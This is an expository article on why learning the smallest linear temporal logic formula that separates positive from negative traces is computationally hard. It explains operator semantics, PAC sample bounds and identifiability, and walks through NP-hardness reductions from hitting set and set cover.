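# The computational hardness of learning minimal linear temporal logic formulas from traces

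## Traces, temporal formulas and the learning problem

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a specification language for concurrent programs, and engineers now use it to verify software and hardware, monitor running systems and plan the motion of robots. A formula can express a requirement such as "visit a, then b, and never enter c". Usually a person writes the formula and a program checks a system against it. In the learning problem, a program instead receives a set of recorded behaviours, each marked acceptable or unacceptable, and must find the smallest formula that is true of every acceptable one and false of the others. This is NP-hard even for some logics with only two operators, which means, roughly, that we should not expect to find an algorithm that is always both fast and correct.

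The learning problem arose from a shortage of specifications for verification tools to check against. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) calls the lack of usable specifications a major bottleneck, because writing them by hand is tedious and error-prone. Attempts to generate properties of code automatically go back to the 1970s. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) credits the name "specification mining" to Ammons, Bodík and Larus, and reports that the early tools looked for simple fixed patterns. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) presented what was to their knowledge the first algorithm that learns unrestricted LTL formulas without templates from the user. They had in mind debugging and the reverse engineering of malware, where a short formula that separates the good runs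 from the bad ones can explain what went wrong.

Researchers also use temporal formulas in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error. A formula can state the agent's task, and researchers have used such formulas both to guide the agent's policy and to constrain it. For example, the method in *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) evaluates a formula on the finite trace of each run.

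### Recording a task as a trace

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses the example of a mobile robot that picks up objects and delivers them. Two facts matter at each moment: whether the robot is picking something up and whether it is delivering something. Logicians call these facts atomic propositions. A trace is a finite sequence of positions, one for each moment, each with the set of atomic propositions that hold there.

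The user in the example accepts the trace {pickup}; {deliver}, which has two positions, and rejects {pickup, deliver}, where both things happen in a single position. What the user wants is that a delivery follows every pickup, with no other pickup in between. In LTL this becomes

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

Much of the theory uses simpler traces, in which every position carries exactly one letter. Such a trace is a word, and one can write it without braces. For example, aab has a at its first and second positions and b at its third.

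### What the operators mean

A temporal formula is true or false at a position of a trace. The trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at position 1. The table defines each operator and gives an example formula, with one word that satisfies it and one that does not.

| Formula | True at a position when | True on | False on |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | the position carries a | ab | ba |
| ¬a ("not") | a is false there | ba | ab |
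| a ∧ X b ("and") | both parts are true there | ab | aa |
| a ∨ X a ("or") | at least one part is true there | ba | bba |
| a → X b ("implies") | the left part is false there, or the right part is true | ba | aa |
| X b ("next") | there is a next position, and b is true at it | ab | aab |
| F b ("eventually") | b is true there or at some later position | aab | aaa |
| G a ("always") | a is true there and at every later position | aaa | aab |
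| a U b ("until") | b is true there or later, and a is true at every position before that | aab | acb |

"Until" needs some care. In the formal definition of De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, φ U ψ is true at position i if there is a position j, equal to i or later, where ψ is true, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j. So ψ really has to arrive: a U b is false on aaa. If ψ is true straight away, φ need not hold at all, and a U b is true on the one-letter word b. The other two long-range operators are abbreviations. F φ is "true U φ", and G φ is ¬F¬φ, i.e. φ never fails. (In a logic without U and without negation these abbreviations are not available, and F and G then count as separate operators. This matters for the hardness results, because several of them concern exactly such logics.)

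At the last position of a trace, X φ is false for every φ, since there is no next position. ¬X a and X ¬a are therefore not equivalent, because on the word a the first is true and the second is false. Some authors add a "weak next" operator, which is always true at the last position, and then write the ordinary next as X! to distinguish them.

The robot's formula holds on the trace {pickup}; {deliver}. The only pickup is at position 1, and "¬pickup U deliver" is true at position 2 because a delivery occurs there. The formula fails on {pickup, deliver} because it requires a next position after the pickup, and the trace has none. It also fails on {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver} because a second pickup comes before the delivery required by the first.

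### Finite and infinite traces

Pnueli's logic uses infinite traces to describe systems that never stop, such as an operating system. Planning and business processes mostly involve runs that end, and *Time to Reason* (2026) gives this as the reason a finite-trace version, LTLf, was developed. The syntax is the same, but some formulas change their meaning. On an infinite trace, GF a ("at every point, a holds now or later") requires a to hold infinitely often, while FG a requires a to hold forever from some point on. The infinite word abababab... satisfies GF a but not FG a. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both formulas mean that a holds at the last position.

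Several papers on learning use infinite traces, but only ones that eventually repeat, so that a computer can store them. Such a trace has the form $uv^\omega$, a finite beginning u followed by a finite block v repeated forever, and Neider and Gavran store it as the pair (u, v). Evaluating a formula on it is no harder than on a finite trace. Bordais and Neider (2025) observe in *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings* that the rest of the trace is the same from any two positions in the repeating part that are a whole number of blocks apart, so it is enough to track the first |u| + |v| positions. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) judge in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* that the choice between finite and infinite traces has little, though some, influence on complexity. For example, a formula that begins with ten X operators is false on every finite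 trace of ten letters or fewer, whereas an infinite trace is never too short to satisfy a formula.

### The learning problem

The input to the learner is a sample: a finite set P of positive traces and a finite set N of negative ones. A separating formula is true on every trace in P and false on every trace in N. Its size is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, so each occurrence of a letter or an operator counts once, and F(a ∧ F b) has size 5. The sample is fixed, and the learner may not ask about further traces. This is passive learning. (Roy and Huang's learner is an active one: it chooses new traces and asks the user to label them.)

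The task has two versions. In the search version, which Bathie and colleagues use, the learner must output a separating formula of minimal size, since a small formula is easier to read and less likely to merely list the differences in the sample. In the decision version, the input also includes a number k, and the learner must decide whether a separating formula of size at most k exists. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, study the decision version because complexity theory deals most easily with yes/no questions. The search version is at least as hard, because anyone who can find a smallest formula can answer the decision question by comparing its size with k.

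Mascle and colleagues give a small example with positive words P = {ab, aab} and negative words N = {ba, b}. The formula a, which looks only at the first position, separates the sample because both positive words begin with a and both negative words begin with b. It has size 1, the smallest possible. The larger formulas F b and a U b do not separate the sample, since they are true on all four words. The formula a ∧ F b does, but it has size 4.

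Now let P = {ab} and N = {aab}. Both words begin with a, so neither a nor b separates them. The operators X, F, G, ∧ and ∨ give six formulas of size 2, namely X, F or G in front of a or b. F a and F b are true on both words, G a and G b are false on both, and X a is true on aab but not on ab. X b is the only one that separates the words correctly, since it is true on ab and false on aab.

A smallest separating formula may not be the one the user intended. "X deliver" separates the robot's two labelled traces, but unlike the intended formula, it requires a delivery at the second position and ignores pickups. Roy and Huang's learner needed 16 labelled traces to reach the intended formula when given a hint in plain English, and 20 without the hint.

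### Checking a formula is cheap

The formula F(a ∧ X b) means "at some point a is immediately followed by b". To check it on the trace baab, one can evaluate it from the inside out, with one row for each subformula and one bit for each position in the trace.

| Part | 1 (b) | 2 (a) | 3 (a) | 4 (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a ∧ X b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
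| F(a ∧ X b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The row for X b is the row for b shifted one place to the left, with a 0 at the end. The row for φ ∧ ψ is the bitwise AND of the rows for φ and ψ. A single pass from right to left computes the row for F φ, which has a 1 at every position up to and including the last 1 in the row for φ. "Until" also takes a single pass from the right, since φ U ψ is true at a position if ψ is true there, or if φ is true there and φ U ψ is true at the next position. The first bit of the last row is the answer, which in this case is true.

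Checking a formula against the sample thus takes about one step per part of the formula per position of the sample. For a formula of size 20 and 100 traces of 1,000 positions, that is around two million steps, a trivial amount for a computer. Checking is this fast because the traces are given. Given only a formula, deciding whether *any* finite trace satisfies it is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe is harder than NP. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that the problem becomes NP-complete if the length of the trace is also limited.

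The obvious way to find a separating formula is to try all formulas in order of size, but their number grows quickly. Over two letters and the operators X, F, G, ∧ and ∨, there are 658 formulas of size 5, about 4.3 million of size 10 and more than 400 trillion of size 20. Mascle and colleagues analyse a naive algorithm whose running time grows linearly with the number and length of the traces but exponentially in k.

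A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy. There are astronomically many routes between two distant towns, but a navigation device finds the shortest one quickly because it doesn't have to examine most of them. A better learning algorithm might likewise find a minimal formula without examining most candidates, and ruling this out requires some theory.

### Polynomial time, NP and reductions

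An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, the length of its input. An algorithm that takes n² steps runs four times longer when the input doubles in length, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps runs twice as long with each added symbol and soon becomes impractical even on modest inputs. P is the class of yes/no problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm. It is a convenient approximation of the problems that can be solved in practice, but a rough one, since an algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps would be useless.

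NP is the class of yes/no problems where every "yes" has a proof that one can check in polynomial time. In the hitting set problem, for example, we are given a list of committees and a number k, and must decide whether some group of at most k people includes a member of every committee. We can check a proposed group by reading through the list, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the converse holds, meaning P = NP, is an open question, and most researchers expect that it does not.

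The decision version of formula learning fits this pattern. The proof of a "yes" answer is a separating formula, which can be checked with the table of bits. The length of this proof relative to the input depends on how k is written. In binary, the number 1,024 takes 11 digits, while a formula of that size has 1,024 nodes, so a proof could in principle be exponentially longer than the input. Bordais and colleagues avoid this by writing k in unary, as a row of k marks. Mascle and colleagues write k in binary and prove that whenever a separating formula exists, one of polynomial size exists.

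A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, which translates the instance of A and runs the algorithm for B on the result. So if A is hard, B must be hard. To prove that learning is hard, we must therefore translate instances of a problem already known to be hard into samples of traces, not the reverse.

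A simple reduction turns a sample of words into traces like the robot's from earlier by replacing each letter c with the set {c}. Exactly the same formulas, with the same sizes, separate the new sample, so the answer for any k does not change. Mascle and colleagues use this reduction to extend their hardness results from words to traces of propositions.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Because reductions can be chained, a single reduction from a known NP-complete problem is enough to prove a problem NP-hard. Hardness proofs for formula learning usually reduce from hitting set, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP and prove that P = NP.

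Such a result is conditional, because nobody has proved that P and NP differ, and it concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no method is fast on *every* sample, but some method may still be fast on the samples that arise in practice. For example, the satisfiability problem of propositional logic, SAT, is NP-complete, yet Neider and Gavran remark that modern solvers can handle SAT formulas with millions of variables.

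## What "smallest formula" means and why learners look for it

If the size of the formula doesn't matter, separating a sample is easy. Take a positive word such as aab. The formula a ∧ X(a ∧ X G b) spells it out letter by letter, and the G at the end means that nothing but b may follow. Only aab, aabb, aabbb and so on satisfy it. To separate a whole sample, write one such formula for each positive word and join them with ∨. For the earlier sample with P = {ab, aab} and N = {ba, b}, this gives

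(a ∧ X G b) ∨ (a ∧ X(a ∧ X G b)).

The formula is true on both positive words and false on both negative ones. A computer can write it down about as fast as it can read the sample. Its size is three times the total length of the positive words, minus one. For this sample, its size is 14, while the smallest separating formula, `a`, has size 1.

The construction fails when a negative word is a positive word with its last letter repeated, as with P = {ab} and N = {abb}. Mascle and colleagues prove that no other formula over X, F, G, ∧ and ∨ works either, because every such formula that is true on ab is also true on abb. With negation, ¬X X b separates the two words. Without X, even fewer samples are separable. Repeating a letter never changes whether a formula built from F, G, ∧ and ∨ is true, so no such formula separates ab from aab, although X b does. For logics with both ∧ and ∨, Mascle and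 colleagues' proofs give a quick test of whether any separating formula exists, so the hardness of learning in these logics comes entirely from requiring the formula to be small.

Without the demand for a smallest formula, a learner can memorise the sample. Suppose the traces are random words of 20 letters over a and b, and a word is acceptable when it begins with a. In a sample of 1,000 labelled words, about 500 are positive, and a formula that spells out each of these is true on them and on no other word of that length. It therefore wrongly rejects more than 99.9% of the 524,288 acceptable words. Neider and Gavran describe a similar construction for infinite traces, which records the first position where each positive trace differs from each negative one, and they dismiss it as overfitting.

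The other common reason is readability, which *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) connects with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025), which deals with systems that move at random between states, caps the size to avoid overfitting and to guarantee that the learner stops. Ordinary LTL doesn't need a cap to guarantee stopping, because a learner that tries sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on must stop at or before the size of the spelled-out formula.

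### Two ways to count

Formula size has two common definitions. Mascle and colleagues count the nodes of the syntax tree, as do Bathie and colleagues for their learner Bolt. Bordais and colleagues count distinct subformulas instead, so a subformula that occurs twice counts once. Neider and Gavran do the same, because their SAT encoding gives each distinct subformula a number that larger formulas can refer to any number of times.

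The spelled-out formula above shows the difference. Its syntax tree has 14 nodes, but it has only eight distinct subformulas:

- a
- b
- G b
- X G b
- a ∧ X G b
- X(a ∧ X G b)
- a ∧ X(a ∧ X G b)
- the whole formula

The choice of definition can change which of two formulas is smaller. A formula with nine X operators in front of a has size 10 under both definitions. If it and the earlier formula both separated some sample, a learner that counts tree nodes would prefer the new formula (10 against 14), while a learner that counts subformulas would prefer the earlier one (8 against 10).

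A formula's syntax tree can have far more nodes than the formula has distinct subformulas. If we start with a and repeatedly replace the current formula φ with F φ ∧ X φ, each round adds three distinct subformulas but more than doubles the number of tree nodes. After ten rounds there are 31 distinct subformulas and 4,093 tree nodes. People rarely write formulas like this, but one still shouldn't compare the sizes reported for two learners without checking how size was measured for each. Size also depends on the set of operators. G a has size 2 if G is an operator of the logic, and size 4 if it is shorthand for ¬F¬a.

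The choice of definition matters less for hardness. Under either definition, a formula that mentions m different letters has size at least 2m − 1, since it needs m letters and at least m − 1 operators to join them. Several of the hardness proofs rely on this inequality, and researchers have proved NP-hardness for both definitions.

### How many traces are enough

Learners also have a mathematical reason to prefer small formulas, because one that fits enough traces will probably classify new traces correctly. Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning makes this precise.

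Suppose an unknown formula determines the labels, and the traces come independently from one probability distribution. Suppose also that the learner picks its formula from a finite class H that contains the unknown formula and that we fix before seeing the data. The error of a formula is the probability that it mislabels a new trace from the same distribution.

Consider a formula with error greater than ε. It labels one random trace correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore labels m independent traces correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad formulas, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is less than |H| e^(−εm). This is at most δ whenever

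m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many traces, the probability is at least 1 − δ that *every* formula in H that fits the sample has error at most ε, so the bound holds regardless of how the learner found its formula.

To get numbers out of this we need to know how many formulas there are. Over three letters and the operators X, F, G, ∧ and ∨, Mascle and colleagues' count gives at most 32ᵏ formulas of size up to k. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence we set ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and then

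- for size 10, the bound is 10 × (34.66 + 3.00), or about 377 traces
- for size 30, it is 10 × (103.97 + 3.00), or about 1,070 traces.

These numbers are too high because 32ᵏ overcounts the formulas. There are about 20 million formulas of size up to 10, for which the bound gives about 200 traces. If size is measured in distinct subformulas instead of tree nodes, the class is larger, but a rough count for size 10 still gives only about 575 traces.

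A learner that returns a smallest separating formula has this guarantee even when it isn't given the size of the unknown formula. If the unknown formula has size 10, it separates the sample itself, so the smallest separating formula has size at most 10 and 377 traces are enough. If a faster learner may return a formula up to three times the minimum size, its output has size at most 30. The guarantee then still holds, but with 1,070 traces instead of 377.

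The argument fails when the formula grows as fast as the sample. In the example with 20-letter words, each new positive word adds 60 nodes to the spelled-out formula, which raises the number of traces the bound requires by about 2,000, so the sample is never large enough. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth identified the condition that avoids this. As *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) summarises it, the learner must fit the sample with a hypothesis whose complexity is at most a polynomial in the target's complexity times a factor that grows more slowly than the sample. They called such learners Occam algorithms.

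Some natural alternatives to searching by size need many more examples. *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts* (ten Cate, Funk and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a different family of logics, used to describe classes of objects in databases. If the learner tries sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, the number of examples it needs grows only linearly with the size of the target. This remains true for other reasonable definitions of size, and if the learner doubles the size limit at each step. If the learner instead always picks the most specific or the most general fitting concept, no polynomial number of examples is enough.

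All of this assumes that the traces are independent and come from the same distribution as the traces on which we later use the formula. That is reasonable for separate runs of a program under normal use, but much less so for traces that an engineer picked because they looked suspicious, or for pieces cut from one long recording. When the assumption fails, the bound no longer applies, however small the formula is.

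### Accurate learning and the smallest formula

Finding a smallest formula, predicting labels accurately and identifying the formula the user had in mind are separate tasks, and a hardness result for one does not determine whether the others are hard.

Mascle and colleagues prove, for example, that finding a smallest separating formula in the logic LTL(X, ∧) is NP-hard, even over two letters. They also show that every satisfiable formula of this logic amounts to a list of positions and the letter that each must carry. This makes accurate learning easy. The learner finds every position at which all the positive words carry the same letter, and requires exactly those letters. Every requirement in the unknown formula holds on all the positive words, so the learner's formula includes it and therefore rejects every negative word too.

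For words of up to 100 letters over {a, b}, each position is either free or requires one of the two letters, so there are at most 3¹⁰⁰ such lists. With the same ε and δ as before, the bound is about 1,130 traces. An algorithm that does little more than read the sample therefore predicts accurately, even though finding the smallest formula in this logic is NP-hard. Its formula may be far from minimal, since it includes every requirement that the positive words meet by coincidence, but such coincidences become rarer as the sample grows.

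Accurate learning is also hard for richer logics, though for a different reason. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant proved that a polynomial-time algorithm that learns Boolean formulas accurately could be used to break well-known public-key cryptosystems. Their result holds whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes, so a learner can't avoid this hardness by giving up minimality, or even by outputting something other than a formula.

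This result carries over to full LTL. A Boolean formula is an LTL formula without temporal operators, and an assignment of truth values can be written as a trace with one position, labeled with the true variables. An efficient and accurate learner for LTL would therefore also learn Boolean formulas. The argument works even with a two-letter alphabet. We can write an assignment to n variables as a word of n letters, with a at position i if variable i is true and b if it is false. Variable i then becomes a preceded by i − 1 X operators, and its negation becomes b preceded by the same operators. This turns a Boolean formula into a formula of LTL(X, ∧, ∨) that is larger by a factor of at most about n.

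The obstacle remains even if the learner can ask questions. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov consider learners that can choose examples and ask for their labels, as Roy and Huang's learner does with traces. On standard assumptions, such as that RSA encryption can't be inverted efficiently, no polynomial-time algorithm of this kind can predict Boolean formulas either. The translation to single-position traces still works. A formula without temporal operators depends only on a trace's first position, so a question about a longer trace can be answered by looking at that position.

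Like NP-hardness, these are worst-case results, and they concern formulas and distributions in which someone could hide a cryptographic key. We can infer little from them about a formula such as "a delivery follows every pickup". They also depend on the logic, because the translation needs ∨ or negation, which LTL(X, ∧) lacks.

### When traces fail to single out a formula

A sample can have several smallest separating formulas that mean different things. Let P = {ab} and N = {aa}. No formula of size 1 separates the two words, since a is true on both and b is false on both. At size 2, both X b and F b work. X b means that b comes second, and F b means that b comes at some point, so only F b is true on aab. Neither the sample nor formula size gives a reason to choose one over the other, and a user may have meant neither. Someone who had F(a ∧ X b) in mind, "at some point a is immediately followed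 by b", would also label ab positive and aa negative.

Neider and Gavran point out this ambiguity and do not prefer any one of the smallest formulas. Their learner can instead produce more formulas that fit the sample, as alternative explanations. Labeling the trace aab would rule out either X b or F b. But if every trace has two positions and begins with a, X b and F b always agree, so both predict perfectly and more data would never distinguish them.

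What if we may choose any traces we like? ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, ask when some finite set of labelled traces fits only one formula of a given logic, not counting formulas with the same meaning. For instance, let p and q be propositions that may hold together, and consider p ∧ X p in the logic with only X and ∧. Three traces of two positions single it out:

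- a positive trace where p holds at both positions
- a negative trace where p holds only at the first
- a negative trace where p holds only at the second.

Once the logic also has ∨, these traces no longer suffice, because (p ∧ X p) ∨ q fits them too.

If formulas can use X and ∨, no finite set of finite traces can distinguish even the formula p from every formula that is not equivalent to it. Let n be the length of the longest trace in the set. The formula p ∨ Xⁿ p, where Xⁿ stands for n copies of X, has the same truth value as p on every trace in the set, because none has a position n + 1. But the two formulas differ on a longer trace where p is false at position 1 and true at position n + 1.

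The same problem arises with F and ∧. F(p ∧ q) requires a position where p and q hold together, while F(p ∧ F(q ∧ F(p ∧ ...))) alternates p and q n times. If p and q hold together somewhere, both formulas are true, because that position satisfies every step of the alternation. If they never do, F(p ∧ q) is false, and the alternating formula needs n separate positions, so it is false on every trace with fewer than n. For any finite set of traces, the two formulas therefore agree on every trace once n is large enough, and the set cannot distinguish them.

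ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues work out exactly which logics avoid the problem on finite traces, when there are at least two propositions. They consider every combination of X, F, U, the Boolean connectives, the constants true and false, and a version of F that means "strictly later". Finite sets of traces can single out every formula only in six small logics and their fragments. One of them has X, "strictly later", ∧ and the constant true. Another has F, ∨ and the two constants. Every logic with U fails, and so does every logic that has all the Boolean connectives and at least one temporal operator.

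More informative examples help somewhat. Two infinite traces are enough to single out F(p ∧ q) among formulas built from F, ∧ and ∨. In the positive one, p and q hold together once, and in the negative one, they alternate forever. But some formulas with just F and ∧ cannot be singled out with infinite traces. ten Cate and colleagues also consider schematic examples, which describe a whole family of finite traces at once, such as "any number of positions, none with both p and q". One positive and one negative schematic example single out F(p ∧ q) among all LTL formulas over p and q on finite traces. They conjecture that some LTL formulas cannot be singled out even with schematic examples.

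Looking for the smallest formula helps because the negative results allow rival formulas of any size. The rival p ∨ Xⁿ p has size n + 3, so a learner that minimizes size would never choose it over p. The same idea works for any formula φ of size k. Only finitely many formulas of size at most k have a different meaning, so a finite sample can include, for each of them, one finite trace on which it disagrees with φ. Any smallest formula that separates this sample must mean the same as φ, and adding more correctly labelled traces does not change this.

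ten Cate and colleagues call such a set a characteristic sample: one that leads a particular learner to the right formula, and keeps it there as more traces arrive. They prove, using a technique of Gold's from 1967, that some learner has characteristic samples for every LTL formula on finite traces. Gold's method uses exponentially many traces. A result by Barzdin and Freivalds reduces the number to a polynomial, but it takes no account of how long the traces are. When ten Cate and colleagues do count the length, by translating the formula into an automaton, their upper bound is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. They leave open whether a construction that avoids automata could do better.

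## How the hardness proofs work

A reduction to formula learning turns each instance of a known hard problem into a sample and a size limit. Proving the reduction correct takes two steps. First, we show that if the instance has a solution, some formula within the size limit separates the sample. This is usually easy, because we design the sample with a particular formula in mind. Second, we show that if any formula within the limit separates the sample, the instance has a solution. This is harder, because the formula can have any shape and might separate the sample through some accidental property that we overlooked.

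Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, gave the first proofs of this kind for temporal formulas. Gold had shown in 1978 that finding a smallest deterministic finite automaton for a sample is NP-hard. Fijalkow and Lagarde proved that the problem stays NP-hard for formulas, even in logics with only two operators, so switching from automata to formulas, which had looked like one way around Gold's result, does not avoid NP-hardness. They later wrote a much longer version of the paper with Corto Mascle. Its current text corrects some details of the 2021 proofs and covers many more logics.

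### From hitting set to "eventually" and "and"

One instance of the hitting set problem has four people, numbered 1 to 4, and two committees, T₁ = {1, 2} and T₂ = {3, 4}. A hitting set must include a member of each committee. Nobody sits on both, so the smallest hitting sets are the pairs with one person from each committee.

The reduction to LTL(F, ∧) uses one letter for each person and an extra letter 0. The single positive word lists everybody in order, so u = 01234. Each committee gives one negative word, which lists everybody who is *not* on that committee:

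- v₁ = 034, which omits 1 and 2
- v₂ = 012, which omits 3 and 4.

The size limit for a group of k people is 3k − 1, which is 5 for a group of two.

A formula can exclude v₁ by requiring a 1 or a 2, and v₂ by requiring a 3 or a 4. The formula F(1 ∧ F 3), which means "a 1 occurs at some point, and a 3 occurs at that point or later", does both. It is true on u and has size 5.

The same recipe works for any number of people and committees. Suppose people c₁ < c₂ < … < cₖ form a hitting set. We write the formula

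F(c₁ ∧ F(c₂ ∧ … ∧ F cₖ)).

The formula has k letters, k copies of F and k − 1 copies of ∧, so its size is 3k − 1. It is true on u, which contains all the letters in increasing order. It is false on every negative word, because the group includes a member of each committee, and that committee's word lacks the member's letter.

The translation is quick. For example, 100 people and 1,000 committees become 1,001 words of at most 101 letters each. The question of whether there is a hitting set of at most 20 people becomes whether there is a separating formula of size at most 59.

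Every word starts with the letter 0, so testing the first letter does not help a formula distinguish between words. The 0 also ensures that no negative word is empty, even if some committee includes everybody.

For the converse, suppose we have a separating formula of size at most 3k − 1. We have to find a hitting set of at most k people in it. Collecting all the letters that the formula mentions might give too many. For k = 2, the limit is five nodes, which leaves room for three letters and two copies of ∧, as in 1 ∧ 2 ∧ 3. If such a formula could separate the sample, the limit would allow groups of three people, and the reduction would give wrong answers. This particular formula can't separate the sample, because a position carries only one letter and so no word satisfies it. Each new letter seems to need its own F as well as its own ∧, which is why the size limit counts three nodes per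 person. To prove this for formulas of every shape, we need a normal form.

### The chain normal form

We call a formula a chain if it has the nested shape F(x₁ ∧ F(x₂ ∧ … ∧ F xᵣ)), where the x's are letters. Mascle and colleagues call this a "fattern", a pattern with an F. We also allow chains without the outermost F, in which case x₁ must be the first letter of the word.

Mascle and colleagues prove that if a formula of LTL(F, ∧) separates a single positive word u from some negative words, then a chain of the same size or smaller does so too, and the letters of this chain occur in u in the same order. Their proof builds the chain from the inside of the formula outwards:

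- A single letter is already a chain without the outermost F.
- For F φ, find a position of u from which φ is true, build the chain for φ there, and put an F in front if it doesn't have one.
- For φ ∧ ψ, build a chain for each part, mark the positions of u that the two chains use, and read off the marked letters from left to right.

As an example, take F 3 ∧ F 1, which also separates our sample. In u = 01234, the chain F 3 uses position 4 and F 1 uses position 2. From left to right, these positions contain 1 and then 3, so the merged chain is F(1 ∧ F 3).

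The merged chain only has to separate this particular sample. It is not equivalent to the original formula, because the word 31 satisfies F 3 ∧ F 1 but not F(1 ∧ F 3). However, the chain is true on u by construction, and it implies the original formula, so every negative word that fails the original formula also fails the chain.

Merging also never makes the formula larger. Two chains with r and s letters have sizes 3r − 1 and 3s − 1, so joining them with ∧ gives size 3(r + s) − 1, the same as one chain with r + s letters. If both chains use the same position, merging makes the formula smaller. For example, F(1 ∧ F 3) ∧ F(2 ∧ F 3) has size 11, while the merged chain F(1 ∧ F(2 ∧ F 3)) has size 8 because it contains the 3 only once. A similar count covers chains without the outermost F.

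This argument depends on having only one positive word. With P = {13, 31} and N = {1, 3}, the formula F 1 ∧ F 3 separates the sample, but no chain does, because the two positive words contain the same letters in opposite orders.

To finish the converse, we shrink any separating formula of size at most 3k − 1 to a chain of at most k letters. If 0 is among them, we can drop it, since every word starts with 0. The remaining letters are in increasing order and stand for a group of at most k people. The letters of each committee's negative word are also in increasing order, so the word would satisfy the chain if it contained all of the chain's letters. It doesn't satisfy the chain, so it lacks at least one of them. The only letters it lacks are the letters for that committee's members, so at least one member is in the group. This holds for every committee, so the group is a hitting set.

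Fijalkow and Lagarde's original proof was slightly different and used a description of everything that LTL(F, ∧) can express. Every satisfiable formula amounts to a list of words whose letters must each occur in the trace in order, possibly with gaps, and sometimes a requirement on the trace's first letter. With one positive word u, we can merge the list into a single word. Apart from the first letter, learning then means finding a shortest word that occurs in this way in u but in none of the negative words.

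This description also shows why the reduction needs many letters. Since F includes the present position, F(a ∧ F a) is equivalent to F a, so only words without immediate repetitions matter. Over the letters a and b, the only such words are finite prefixes of abab… and baba…. A formula can therefore do little more than count alternations between a and b, and Fijalkow and Lagarde call the learning problem almost trivial in this case. Three letters are still enough to encode hitting set, but the proof is much more intricate.

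### Set cover with two letters

With X in place of F, two letters are enough to prove hardness. The proof uses the set cover problem, in which we are given sets S₁, …, S_ℓ and a number k, and must decide whether at most k of the sets together contain every element. This is the hitting set problem with the roles of sets and elements swapped. If we take the set of committees each person sits on, a group of people hits every committee exactly when their sets together contain every committee.

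Suppose we want to cover the elements 1, 2 and 3 using the sets S₁ = {1, 2}, S₂ = {2, 3} and S₃ = {3}. Only S₁ contains 1, and it doesn't contain 3, so a smallest cover has two sets, S₁ and either S₂ or S₃.

In the sample, each set corresponds to a position in the words, and each element corresponds to a negative word. The word for an element has b at the positions of the sets that contain it and a everywhere else. The positive word consists only of a's. All words have one extra position at the end, and one extra negative word has b only at that position.

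| Word | Position 1 (S₁) | Position 2 (S₂) | Position 3 (S₃) | Position 4 (extra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive word | a | a | a | a |
| Negative, element 1 | b | a | a | a |
| Negative, element 2 | b | b | a | a |
| Negative, element 3 | a | b | b | a |
| Negative, extra word | a | a | a | b |

A formula that requires an a at position 1 excludes baaa and bbaa, just as choosing S₁ covers elements 1 and 2. Requiring an a at position 2 excludes abba as well, and requiring an a at position 4 excludes aaab. Together these requirements give

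a ∧ X(a ∧ XXa),

which has size 8. The cover {S₁, S₃} gives a ∧ XX(a ∧ Xa), also of size 8.

At first sight the extra position and the extra word look superfluous. They are there because a formula must pay for every X it takes to reach a position, so late positions cost more than early ones. Imagine nine sets where S₉ alone covers everything, and S₁ and S₂ together do so too. Without the extra column, choosing S₉ would give a formula with eight copies of X and size 9, while choosing S₁ and S₂ would give a ∧ Xa, of size 4. The smallest formula would then correspond to the larger cover. The extra word forces every separating formula to look at the last position, so all of them pay for the same number of X's. After that, each chosen set costs exactly two nodes, an a and an ∧. With ℓ sets, a cover of k sets gives a formula of size ℓ + 1 + 2k, which is 4 + 2·2 = 8 in the example. (Fijalkow and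 Lagarde's 2021 text has ℓ + 2k − 1, which is two too few.)

The converse again needs a normal form, but a simpler one than for F. As we saw earlier, every satisfiable formula of LTL(X, ∧) is equivalent to a list of positions and the letters required at them. Mascle and colleagues show that the shortest way to write such a list is to nest it, so that later requirements reuse the X's of earlier ones. For example, Xa ∧ XXXa has size 7, while the equivalent formula X(a ∧ XXa) has size 6. In general, a nested formula with r requirements, the last of them at position p, has size p + 2(r − 1). Unlike the chains for F, the nested formula is equivalent to the original, so it works with any number of positive words.

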